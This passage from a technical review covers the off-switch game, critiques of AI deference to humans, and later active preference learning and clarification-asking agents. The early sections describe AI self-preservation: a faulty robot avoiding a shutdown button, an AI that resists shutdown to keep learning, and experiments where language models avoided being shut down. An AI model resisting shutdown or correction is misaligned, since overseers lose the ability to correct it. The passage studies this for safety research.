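Imprecise probabilities raise a similar problem. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories now available. Iskandar's cautious rule never gives information a negative value, but only if the decision maker is free to ignore the information, and a robot that defers is not free to ignore it.

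The condition about updating is the hardest to meet. Exact Bayesian updating can take an impractical amount of computation, and any physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure how it will update can be rationally required to refuse free information. Suppose Alice never makes a mistake, but Rob expects to do the opposite of what she wants after one reply in fifty. Deferring is then again worth only 39.68, and Rob should book at once.

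Neth's argument shows that uncertainty about preferences doesn't guarantee deference. It doesn't show how often deference would fail, though Neth thinks misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible. An example of such a failure, also from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

### A confident model with a sign error

The failures so far can occur even when the robot's beliefs are reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that may have a programming error. The robot has a formula for the person's reward and is unsure of only one number in it, $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which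 case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so using the robot does harm on average. Adding a shutdown button does not help. An order to stop is evidence about $\theta$, but the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better for either value of $\theta$, so it assigns the order no value.

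The result improves if the programmers hard-code obedience to the button. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the button works, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for being shut down works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot slightly better off.

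*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for a robot to detect that its model is bad. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey gives a counterexample in which a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the test and then repeatedly chooses the bad action.

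Carey's examples show that the original theorem depends on its assumption that the robot's probabilities are right. The examples are invented games with an assumed error rate, so they don't show how often real systems would get these probabilities wrong.

### Fully updated deference

The robot in the off-switch game can learn about $u$ only by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection and includes an exchange between Russell and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky.

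In Alexander's example, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with probability one third. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer runs for the off switch, it concludes that blue was wrong. A guess between the other two has an even chance of being right, so the AI should accept shutdown rather than guess if people left to themselves would achieve at least half of what it could achieve by guessing correctly. But it would do better still to resist shutdown, find out which of the two is right and make that. Once it has learned everything it can, the off switch can't give it any more useful information. An AI that foresees this has a reason to protect itself from the beginning.

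If the AI's model is right, this may do little harm, since the AI ends up doing what people would have approved. The danger is that people want neither paperclips nor staples. Russell replies that only a badly chosen prior could make an AI certain of such a goal, and that an AI with a broad prior would keep asking and acting cautiously. He adds that staying switched on to observe people is also an action, so the AI should seek permission for that too unless doing so is certain to be harmless.

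Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when further information is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before the AI is certain. An AI with too narrow a prior could then carry out a harmful plan without asking, just as the overconfident flight assistant booked flight A for everyone.

Alexander concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The objection shows that uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer only while it expects to learn from deferring. It doesn't show that the AI's final model would be badly wrong. Russell's reply explains how a good prior would prevent the problem, but not how to write one.

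### How far better models help

Some evidence supports Russell's advice to use broad models. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while a robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person's rationality is limited, a robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the person's preferences instead of relying on a single best estimate. A robot should also model human error accurately, because if it overestimates how often people are wrong, it will ignore good corrections.

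But a robot can be too uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more readily but reduced its usefulness, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the critics still need to show why an AI would ignore a clear warning of catastrophe. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and people can strengthen that evidence by explaining their reasons. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solving maths problems learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. In later tests by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models complied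 once they knew how to comply or why people wanted to shut them down. This suggests that unclear orders caused much of the resistance. However, the task involved no serious harm, and the experiments did not test whether the models estimate the value of information.

A designer can also calculate the value of deference separately, allowing for errors that the robot can't detect. If Rob's range is −10 to 90 and Alice is wrong 2% of the time, making Rob always defer loses 0.32 per booking when his model is right. If the model has a sign error and the true range is −90 to 10, always deferring saves 39.68. The rule is therefore worth having if the chance of a sign error is above 0.8%. Rob can't do this calculation reliably, because the numbers would come from the faulty model. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the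 rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey leaves open how to ensure that.

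## Robots that learn from comparisons and decide when to stop asking

A robot can often learn more by showing a person two movements and asking which they prefer than by proposing one action and learning only whether they accept it. In active reward learning, the robot chooses these comparisons and uses the answers to estimate a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants.

### How one choice changes the estimate

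*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version. The robot summarises each movement $\xi$ by a few features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $R(\xi) = \omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, and has to learn the weights $\omega$. It predicts which of two movements the person will pick using the same noisy response model as Vendrov and colleagues, with rewards in place of utilities and $\tau = 1$. After each choice, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the weights that made the choice likely.

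Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to its user wanting plates fetched quickly or slowly. It shows the user a fast movement and a slow one, and the one that suits the user has a reward 3 higher than the other. The user picks the better movement 95% of the time, so a single choice raises the probability that the user prefers the chosen speed from 50% to 95%. If the two movements are so alike that their rewards differ by only 0.2, the user picks the better one 55% of the time, and a single choice raises that probability only to 55%.

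Bıyık and colleagues choose the comparison with the highest expected information gain. For a query $Q$ with reply $q$, this is

$$I(\omega; q\mid Q) = H(q\mid Q) - E_\omega\big[H(q\mid\omega,Q)\big],$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the reply, and the second is how unsure the person is when answering. In the plate example, the first term is 1 bit for both comparisons. The second is 0.28 bits for the distinct movements and 0.99 for the similar ones, so the gains are 0.72 and 0.007 bits.

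An older method, volume removal, picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights. It gives these two comparisons the same score, because the score depends only on how evenly the replies are expected to split. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no question scores higher on this measure than one that shows the same movement twice. They also let people answer "about equal". With their settings, the model gives this reply a 46% probability when two movements are equally good.

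### A stopping rule in bits

Each question also has a cost $c(Q)$, which the robot subtracts from the information gain. According to the stopping theorem of Bıyık and colleagues, the robot should stop if and only if

$$\max_Q\big[I(\omega;q\mid Q) - c(Q)\big] < 0.$$

The rule looks only one question ahead. The proof relies on diminishing returns. If each reply depends only on the person's weights and independent errors, several replies together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. If the burden of even the best question outweighs the information it provides, asking ten questions must produce a net loss at least ten times as large.

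However, the proof assumes that the later questions are fixed in advance, and a robot that chooses them after hearing earlier replies can sometimes do better. Suppose half of a robot's users care only about its speed, and are evenly split between fast and slow. The other half care only about its path, and are evenly split between high and low. A comparison of speeds gets a reliable answer from the first group and a random one from the second, so it gives half a bit of information. A comparison of paths also gives half a bit, as does the question "speed or path?" if users answer it correctly 89% of the time.

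With a penalty of 0.6 bits per question, a robot following this rule asks nothing. But if it asked "speed or path?" and then the comparison that fits the answer, it would gain 0.50 + 0.89 = 1.39 bits, more than the total penalty of 1.2 bits. One-step stopping is therefore safe for a fixed list of questions, but it can stop too early in a conversation where the follow-up question depends on the previous answer.

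### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method in four simulated settings: an abstract moving system, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. In each, the robot chose from 500,000 randomly generated pairs of movements. In tests with 100 simulated users, the robot learned faster in all four settings when it chose questions by information gain rather than volume removal, and the users made fewer mistakes.

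To test the stopping rule, the researchers gave a question a lower cost when its two movements differed mainly in one feature, because such a comparison may be easier to interpret. The cost also included a constant, which they tuned on 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the first point at which the match between the estimated and true weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row, and calculated the constant that would make the rule stop there. They then averaged these constants. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best point in every setting.

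This is evidence that the rule can detect when learning has levelled off. It doesn't show that the robot asked a reasonable number of questions, because the penalty for asking was not based on anyone's time or patience. The study with real people did not test stopping, because each participant answered 15 questions from each method. It had 15 participants for the simulations and 12 for the physical robot. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulations where they judged the outcome, they preferred the behaviour those questions led to.

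Recent work replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which makes it harder to represent the robot's uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five ways of representing this uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task. Of the three criteria tested for choosing comparisons, only information gain matched or beat random selection for all five methods.

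Most of the answers came from a program. None of the methods did well with answers from a crowd of people, who disagreed with each other. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned reward functions, the five active methods led to about equally good behaviour, although some had predicted people's choices better than others.

### Choosing questions by what they change

An answer can give information, measured in bits, without affecting the choice, as in the repeated flight question. Vendrov and colleagues therefore value a question by how much they expect it to improve the recommendation. They call this measure the expected value of information (EVOI), which is the same as the EVSI, and suggest using it to decide when to stop asking.

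Finding the best question is hard because a shop with a million items has about 500 billion possible pairs. Vendrov and colleagues describe a shortcut by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier. The system starts with any pair, works out which item it would recommend after each possible reply, and uses those two items as the next pair, repeating this until the pair stops changing. If people answer without error, no step lowers the value of the question. The system usually ends up asking people to compare the items it is choosing between.

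A robot in the middle of a task also has to decide when to ask. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, train a robot in advance for many possible users. From this training it gets a function $Q(s,a;\omega)$, the total reward a user with preferences $\omega$ would get if the robot took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acted perfectly for that user. With $r$ for the user's reply, the value of asking the user to compare two actions is

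$$\text{EVOI} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max_a E\big[Q(s,a;\omega)\mid r\big] - \max_a E\big[Q(s,a;\omega)\big].$$

The published formula has the maximum inside the average. Taken literally, that would make every question worth exactly zero, because the robot's expectation after a reply, averaged over the possible replies, equals its current expectation. Their robot chooses the action with the best average, so the version above takes the maximum after averaging.

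The robot asks its most valuable question when that question's value exceeds a threshold. In one example, a car is stuck behind a slower car and can't move left. It asks the user what to do because an impatient user would want it to overtake on the right, while a cautious user would want it to slow down. On an empty road, the car can be just as unsure about the user's patience but have no reason to ask.

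In a study with 22 people, Myers and colleagues compared this method with one that asks when the robot is uncertain and one that asks at random.

| | Value-based | Uncertainty-based | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of a question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap from the user's preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

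The uncertainty-based car mostly repeated the same question, which may happen when a system doesn't check whether the answer can change its action. People also rated the value-based car higher on the other measures, but its lead over the uncertainty-based car was statistically significant only for the timing of questions. In simulated driving and block-pushing, the value-based method did better than both alternatives at similar numbers of questions.

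Myers and colleagues set the threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted. As in the 2019 work, they did not base it on a measured burden on the user.

Myers and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is short-sighted in two ways. The function $Q$ assumes that the robot will act perfectly for the user from the next step on, which is too optimistic if the robot still doesn't know what the user wants. The method also assumes that the robot will never ask another question, which is too pessimistic. They suggest that the two errors may partly cancel out, because the robot can ask later, at the points where users' preferences differ. That is plausible if users reply at once, as the method assumes, but if a user needs ten seconds to answer, a robot that waits until the moment of decision will ask too late.

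### When two questions are worth more than their sum

Stopping too early is a more general risk for one-step rules based on value. In the flight example, after one answer of "price", the assistant is 86% sure that its user cares about price. One more question of the same kind is worth 0, but two more are worth 0.58. There is a 12.6% chance that both answers are "time", which would lower the probability that the user cares about price to 27%. The assistant would then switch to flight B, for an expected gain of 4.64.

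The first of these questions is useful only because it can make the second one useful. With probability 2/7, the user answers "time" and the assistant returns to its original 60%, where a question is worth 2.04. Multiplying 2/7 by 2.04 gives 0.58 again.

If the penalty is 0.5 per question, the assistant should still stop asking. If it is 0.1, asking two questions brings a net gain of 0.38 after subtracting the total penalty of 0.2. But a one-step rule, which looks only one question ahead, assigns the next question a value of 0, so the assistant books the flight without asking it.

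Measuring information in bits avoids this problem here, because the next question gives 0.14 bits whatever the assistant does afterwards. Information from a fixed list of questions has diminishing returns, but the value of a decision can have increasing returns, because the decision doesn't improve until the evidence is strong enough to change the action.

One remedy is for the assistant to check, before it stops, whether two, three or five more questions would together be useful enough to justify asking them all. Health economists similarly value a trial with hundreds of patients as a whole instead of one patient at a time. Robotics researchers also use batches to save time. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) develops ways to choose several comparisons at once for this purpose.

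A batch commits the assistant to asking every question in it. With deeper look-ahead, the assistant plans what to do after each reply, and asks the second question only if the first answer is "time". With a penalty of 0.1 per question, this lowers the expected total penalty from 0.20 to 0.13 and raises the net gain from 0.38 to 0.45.

If the assistant may keep asking for as long as it is worthwhile, the net gain rises to 0.81. The best plan is to ask until one answer has come up three more times than the other, counting the answer the assistant already has. This takes 3.7 more questions on average.

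Full look-ahead is easy here because there is only one kind of question and only the difference between the two counts matters. A robot with 1,000 possible comparisons and two replies to each would have to consider eight billion sequences of questions and replies to look three questions ahead. Evaluating a few promising batches of questions takes much less computation and would prevent the mistake in the flight example. But it can miss plans in which the best second question depends on the first reply, such as the one about speed and path.

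### Stopping on a bound on regret

Another approach is to consider how much worse the system's current choice could be for the person than the best option. This difference in value is called regret. Vendrov and colleagues mention minimax regret as a popular criterion for systems that have only a range of preferences the person might hold, without probabilities. Such a system picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

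Suppose users differ in the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, that they put on price. Flight A is worth $10w$ and flight B is worth $9-6w$. A could be worse than B by up to 9, for a user who cares only about time, and B could be worse than A by up to 7. The assistant would therefore book B, with a maximum regret of 7. If a reliable answer then shows that $w$ is at least 0.5, the assistant switches to A, which can now be worse than B by at most 1. If the answer shows that $w$ is below 0.5, B is certainly the better flight.

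The system can safely stop asking when its maximum regret, the most its current choice could lose compared with the best one, is less than the burden of one question. No amount of further information could gain more than that. The system may still ask too much under this rule, because the possible loss can be large even when no question would reduce it enough to justify asking.

The rule also fails when answers can be wrong. Even after twenty answers of "price", the user may still care about time, so the maximum regret of booking A never falls. Systems that work with probabilities can instead limit the expected regret, as Chajewska and colleagues did for prenatal testing, or require the regret to be small with, say, 95% probability.

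A robot that learns by watching people can use the second version to test whether it has seen enough demonstrations. It draws many reward functions from its posterior and calculates how much its current plan would lose under each one. It stops asking for more demonstrations when 95% of these losses are below a chosen limit.

In the original flight example, with two kinds of user, the assistant would keep asking after one answer of "price", because a 14% chance of losing 9 remains. It would stop after two, when the chance is 4%. But like a fixed confidence threshold, a 95% test ignores how bad the remaining 5% of cases are, so it would let the assistant book flight A despite a 5% chance of a missed funeral. Limiting the expected regret avoids this problem.

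### Buying labels to train a language model

Developers train language models on large numbers of comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. These labels affect every answer the trained model gives, so, as with a clinical trial, their benefit grows with the number of later decisions. A label that costs $1 pays for itself if it makes each of 100 million answers worth a millionth of a cent more. For a widely used model, choosing the labels that teach it the most therefore matters more than deciding whether to buy one more.

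Actively choosing which comparisons to label is not always better than choosing them at random. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their active method picked the prompts where the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs of responses to those prompts that the model itself rated furthest apart. It did not consistently improve on random pairs, and each round of selecting and training took about 20 times as long.

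Active selection did help in one respect. With the small model Gemma-2B, random selection sometimes damaged the model's general abilities, lowering average benchmark scores by 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, while active selection kept scores nearly unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested one active method on models with up to 7 billion parameters and used AI judges as labelers, so larger models or human labels could give different results.

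Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found much larger differences between methods. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, selected two, and used an AI judge to pick the better one. They used the labels to train a language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

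| How the method picks a pair | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely the best, one likely the worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large and a small model, with no labels (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

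Training a language model on the most uncertain comparisons gave worse results than training it on random ones. Choosing comparisons with DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear difference between a good and a bad response gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two good ones.

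The last row needed no judge, because the large model's response always counts as the better one. For DPO on these prompts, bought labels therefore did not raise the average score. The unlabelled pairs were much less useful for training a reward model and also did worse with two other training algorithms.

Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with a large gap, but found little benefit. One likely reason is that all their responses came from the model being trained, so the differences in quality were probably smaller than among responses from 30 models.

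Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite, which is to label pairs that are close in quality. They want a reward model that correctly predicts the preferred response in every pair. A pair therefore needs more labels only while its range of plausible differences in quality includes zero. Once the estimated difference is clearly above zero, labeling can stop, even if the exact size is still very uncertain. In tests on real and synthetic preferences, their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones.

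This makes sense when every pair counts equally, but it can waste money when some mistakes are worse than others. In their analysis, halving the true difference between two responses roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to settle which is better, but it also halves what a user loses if the model gets it wrong.

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The team generated 16 responses to each prompt and picked the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, this meant comparing "positive" with "neutral" instead of two ways of saying "positive". With fewer than 20,000 labels, their 9-billion-parameter model did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000.

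Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction in labels, because the new method also updated the model after every 64 labels, while the ordinary method collected all its labels before training. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

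Those curves can show how a developer might decide when to stop buying. They have the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is how often people prefer the trained model's response to the original model's after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Suppose the model will give $N$ answers, each answer is worth $v\,w(n)$, and each label costs $c$. The net benefit is highest at

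$$n^* = \left(\frac{N v\, b\, a^b}{2c}\right)^{1/(1+b)}.$$

If $b$ were 0.5, a model with ten times as many users would justify about 4.6 times as many labels.

How much to ask also depends on how well the developer can do without more human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a small classifier that learns from 500 labels and then labels the remaining data itself. With DPO, a developer who used only original labels needed between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to do better than this method. A developer who already has 500 labels could therefore gain less from buying another 200 than from making fuller use of the first 500.

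AI judges are another substitute, but they can be biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) combines 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 labels from an AI judge, and measures success by estimated regret. Its method of choosing labels had lower average regret than a rival method at all 15 combinations of human and AI label budgets. For a given number of human labels, its relative advantage shrank as the number of AI labels grew, so a developer who can get many AI labels has less to gain from choosing them carefully.

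## Language-model agents that price each question

A robot's designers have to choose the features that the reward may depend on before the robot can estimate the value of a comparison. An assistant built on a language model can start from an ordinary written request, because the model can supply the possible meanings, the candidate questions and the replies a user might give. Two recent systems use these to decide whether a question is worth asking. *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the probabilities from the language model, while *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the number of values that each missing detail could have.

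### Probabilities from the model itself

The agent built by Dong and colleagues starts with a list of things the user might want. It then repeats five steps.

1. It prompts the language model for a probability for each possibility, and works out which action has the highest expected value.
2. The model writes a few candidate questions, each with a short list of possible replies.
3. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities gives the chance of each reply.
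4. The agent adds each imagined reply to the conversation, prompts the model for its probabilities again, and works out how good the best action would then be.
5. It averages over the replies, then subtracts the value of acting now and the price of a question. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

This is the ENBS with a one-step stopping rule, as in the flight example, except that the new probabilities in step 4 come from another prompt instead of Bayes' rule. This lets the model interpret a reply in context, but its new probabilities may be inconsistent with its old ones.

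Dong and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, on four tasks. In 20 Questions, it had to guess one of 100 animals, with a correct guess worth 1. In a medical version, it had to pick one of 15 diseases using real conversations between doctors and patients, with a correct diagnosis worth 10. In the third task, it saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth used WebShop, a simulated online store, with details such as size and colour removed from the user's request.

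Dong and colleagues compared their agent with four alternatives. One never asked questions, one always asked a fixed number, one was prompted to ask when unsure, and one kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several thresholds and numbers of questions, and compared their agent with whichever did best for each task and price. That is a demanding test, because a developer wouldn't know the best setting in advance. But their agent also had an advantage, because it used the exact price of a question and the exact payoff of each task. A developer would have to supply both numbers, although Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free.

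### Eighteen of twenty, and the exceptions

Dong and colleagues report that the agent matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, but they do not list the 20. Their detailed results cover twelve combinations of model, task and price. The agent was best or tied in nine of them and lost in the other three. In the guessing games with GPT-4.1 and a price of 0.01, always asking 20 questions about an animal and ten about a diagnosis scored 14.40, while the agent scored 14.14. In the shopping task at a price of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and the agent scored 0.52. With Gemini, a threshold rule beat the agent by 0.01 in the same shopping task.

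The agent scored 0.35 at predicting flights after an average of 1.5 questions, using GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question. The best competing methods needed three or four questions to score 0.32.

The next table shows how Gemini's results in the guessing games changed with the price of each question. The published figures are consistent with a total score from ten animal games and one diagnosis.

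| Price per question | Best rival | Rival's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The paper's abstract reports the largest advantage, 1.36 at a price of 0.05. But the detailed results for the same model, games and price give 4.05 for the agent and 3.79 for the best rival, a difference of 0.26. The agent leads in both, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The agent lost at the two highest prices, and at 0.20 it would have done better to ask nothing.

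### Why the agent asked too much

Dong and colleagues don't explain these losses. The likeliest cause, judging from their figures, is that the agent overestimated what its questions were worth.

Gemini's detailed results at a price of 0.05 show where this happened. In the animal games, the agent asked 4.2 questions on average and guessed right 15% of the time. The games therefore averaged 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, while an immediate guess would have scored 0.01. This loss was hard to see in the overall score because the diagnoses scored 4.65 each. If the agent had guessed every animal immediately and diagnosed as well as it did at 0.05, it would have scored about 3.7 even at a price of 0.20.

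If all 100 animals are equally likely, a guess made before the first question is right one time in 100. After a yes-or-no answer, the agent can name one of the animals that fit, and will be right two times in 100. The first question is therefore worth 0.01, or at most 0.02 if "maybe" is a third possible reply. An agent that asks it at a price of 0.05 must have overestimated its value. In a sample game in the paper, the model's confidence was 5% and the calculated value of a question was 0.26.

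At low prices, these overestimates help. Seven good yes-or-no questions can single out any of 100 animals, so at a price of 0.05 a perfect player would gain 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 by asking them. A one-step rule with correct values would never ask anything, because the first question alone isn't worth its price. The agent's overestimates made up for its short-sighted rule, and with GPT-4.1 it asked about 11 questions per game and got 74% of the animals right. At prices of 0.10 or 0.20, asking many questions about an animal is rarely worthwhile, so the overestimates only do harm.

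The overestimates could come from step 4. Suppose the flight assistant is 60% sure that its user cares about price, and considers asking whether the user is bringing a suitcase, which has nothing to do with the choice. If the model raises its probability to 70% after either reply, just because the conversation is longer, the value of flight A appears to rise from 6 to 7. The question then seems to be worth 1, twice the usual cost of asking, although it is actually worth nothing. Picking the best of several noisy estimates adds to the upward bias.

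There is some evidence that models do this. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a city-guessing game and inserted an exchange that added no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes". The probability that a model gave to its own answer being true rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points across four models, and by 14.6 points in one of them. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence in words, which is closer to what Dong's agent does, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

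A designer could prevent this error by applying Bayes' rule to the replies the model predicted in step 3. The new probabilities would then average back to the old ones, and the suitcase question would have a value of zero. But an agent that valued each question correctly would also give up on the animals immediately, so it would need to value several questions together.

### Whether models know how unsure they are

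Dong and colleagues checked calibration, meaning whether each model's most likely possibility was right as often as its stated probability implied. Both models were reasonably well calibrated for animals and less so for diseases, perhaps because symptoms are a noisy guide to disease. The check covers only the current best guess, not the probabilities a model gives after an imagined reply, so those could still be too high in the animal games.

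Other researchers found much worse calibration. Zhang and colleagues gave four open-weight models from 2024 a fixed series of clues from 20 Questions and asked for a guess and a confidence after each clue. The stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 48 to 68 percentage points on average. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right about a third of the time, and its stated confidence was off by about 60 points. That gap fell to 13 points when the researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to the clues being sufficient to determine the answer. For another large model, Qwen2.5 72B, the gap on this measure was still 46 points. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes a method that corrects a model's confidence at every turn of a conversation.

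Newer models can be overconfident too. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that GPT-5.1 overestimated its chance of completing the task on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 points. Completing a task depends on skill as well as on knowing what the user wants.

One response is to ignore the model's probabilities. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) has a language model list possible solutions to a request, such as different programs that "search for an item in a list". The model also writes several questions and works out the answer each solution implies. The system asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly, which has the highest expected information gain if all solutions are equally likely.

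In an animal game with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, this worked better than weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities, which Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude favoured the wrong animals. Information gain also avoids the problem with the first animal question, because a question that halves the list provides one bit whether the list has 100 animals or two. However, the system treats every question as equally burdensome, and Kobalczyk and colleagues do not settle when it should stop asking.

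### SAGE-Agent and missing details

SAGE-Agent, the system by Suri and colleagues, also avoids stated probabilities. It is for assistants that use software tools, each with parameters to fill in, such as the recipient of a message or the date of a flight. A language model drafts the possible tool calls and marks the parameters it can't fill in from the request.

The agent gives a parameter that the model has filled in a probability of 1. A missing parameter with $n$ possible values gets $1/n$, and one with unlimited values, such as free text, gets 0.0001. Multiplying these gives $\pi(c)$, the probability that call $c$ is exactly what the user wants. For a question $q$ with reply $r$, the agent then calculates

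$$\text{EVPI}(q) = E_r\Big[\max_c \pi(c\mid q,r)\Big] - \max_c \pi(c).$$

This is how much the answer is expected to raise the chance of making exactly the right call. From this the agent subtracts a redundancy cost,

$$\text{Cost}(q) = \lambda \sum_{a} n_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times it has already asked about parameter $a$, and the sum covers the parameters in the question. The first question about anything is therefore free. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 0.5, which is enough to rule out most repeats. If two values remain and are equally likely, a reliable answer gains 0.5 and a second question about them has a penalty of 0.5. The agent won't ask again, even if the user misread the question the first time.

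The agent stops asking when the best question's score is less than a tenth of the best call's probability, when that probability is high enough, or when it has reached its question limit. Because the first threshold is relative, the agent doesn't give up early the way a correct one-step rule with a fixed penalty per question would. For example, a question whose answer would raise the chance of success from 1% to 2% easily passes.

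The same limit also rarely rules out a first question. An answer that settles a parameter with two possible values doubles the probability of the best call, so it always exceeds the 10% limit. As a result, whether the agent asks depends largely on which parameters the language model marks as missing.

Suri and colleagues tested the agent on ClarifyBench, a benchmark they built from tasks in document editing, vehicle control, stock trading, travel and file management. A language model that knows the correct details simulates the user, answering questions and making follow-up requests. The table shows the results with GPT-4o on ambiguous requests.

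| Method | Tool calls fully correct | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Agent prompted to look for ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Agent shown each tool's parameters | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

SAGE-Agent made more correct calls than any of the others and asked far fewer questions. The results vary widely, though. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across tasks, the four-point lead in correct calls could be due to chance, but the reduction in questions is too large to be explained that way. The penalty for repeats explains part of this reduction. In a smaller test, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and hardly changed accuracy.

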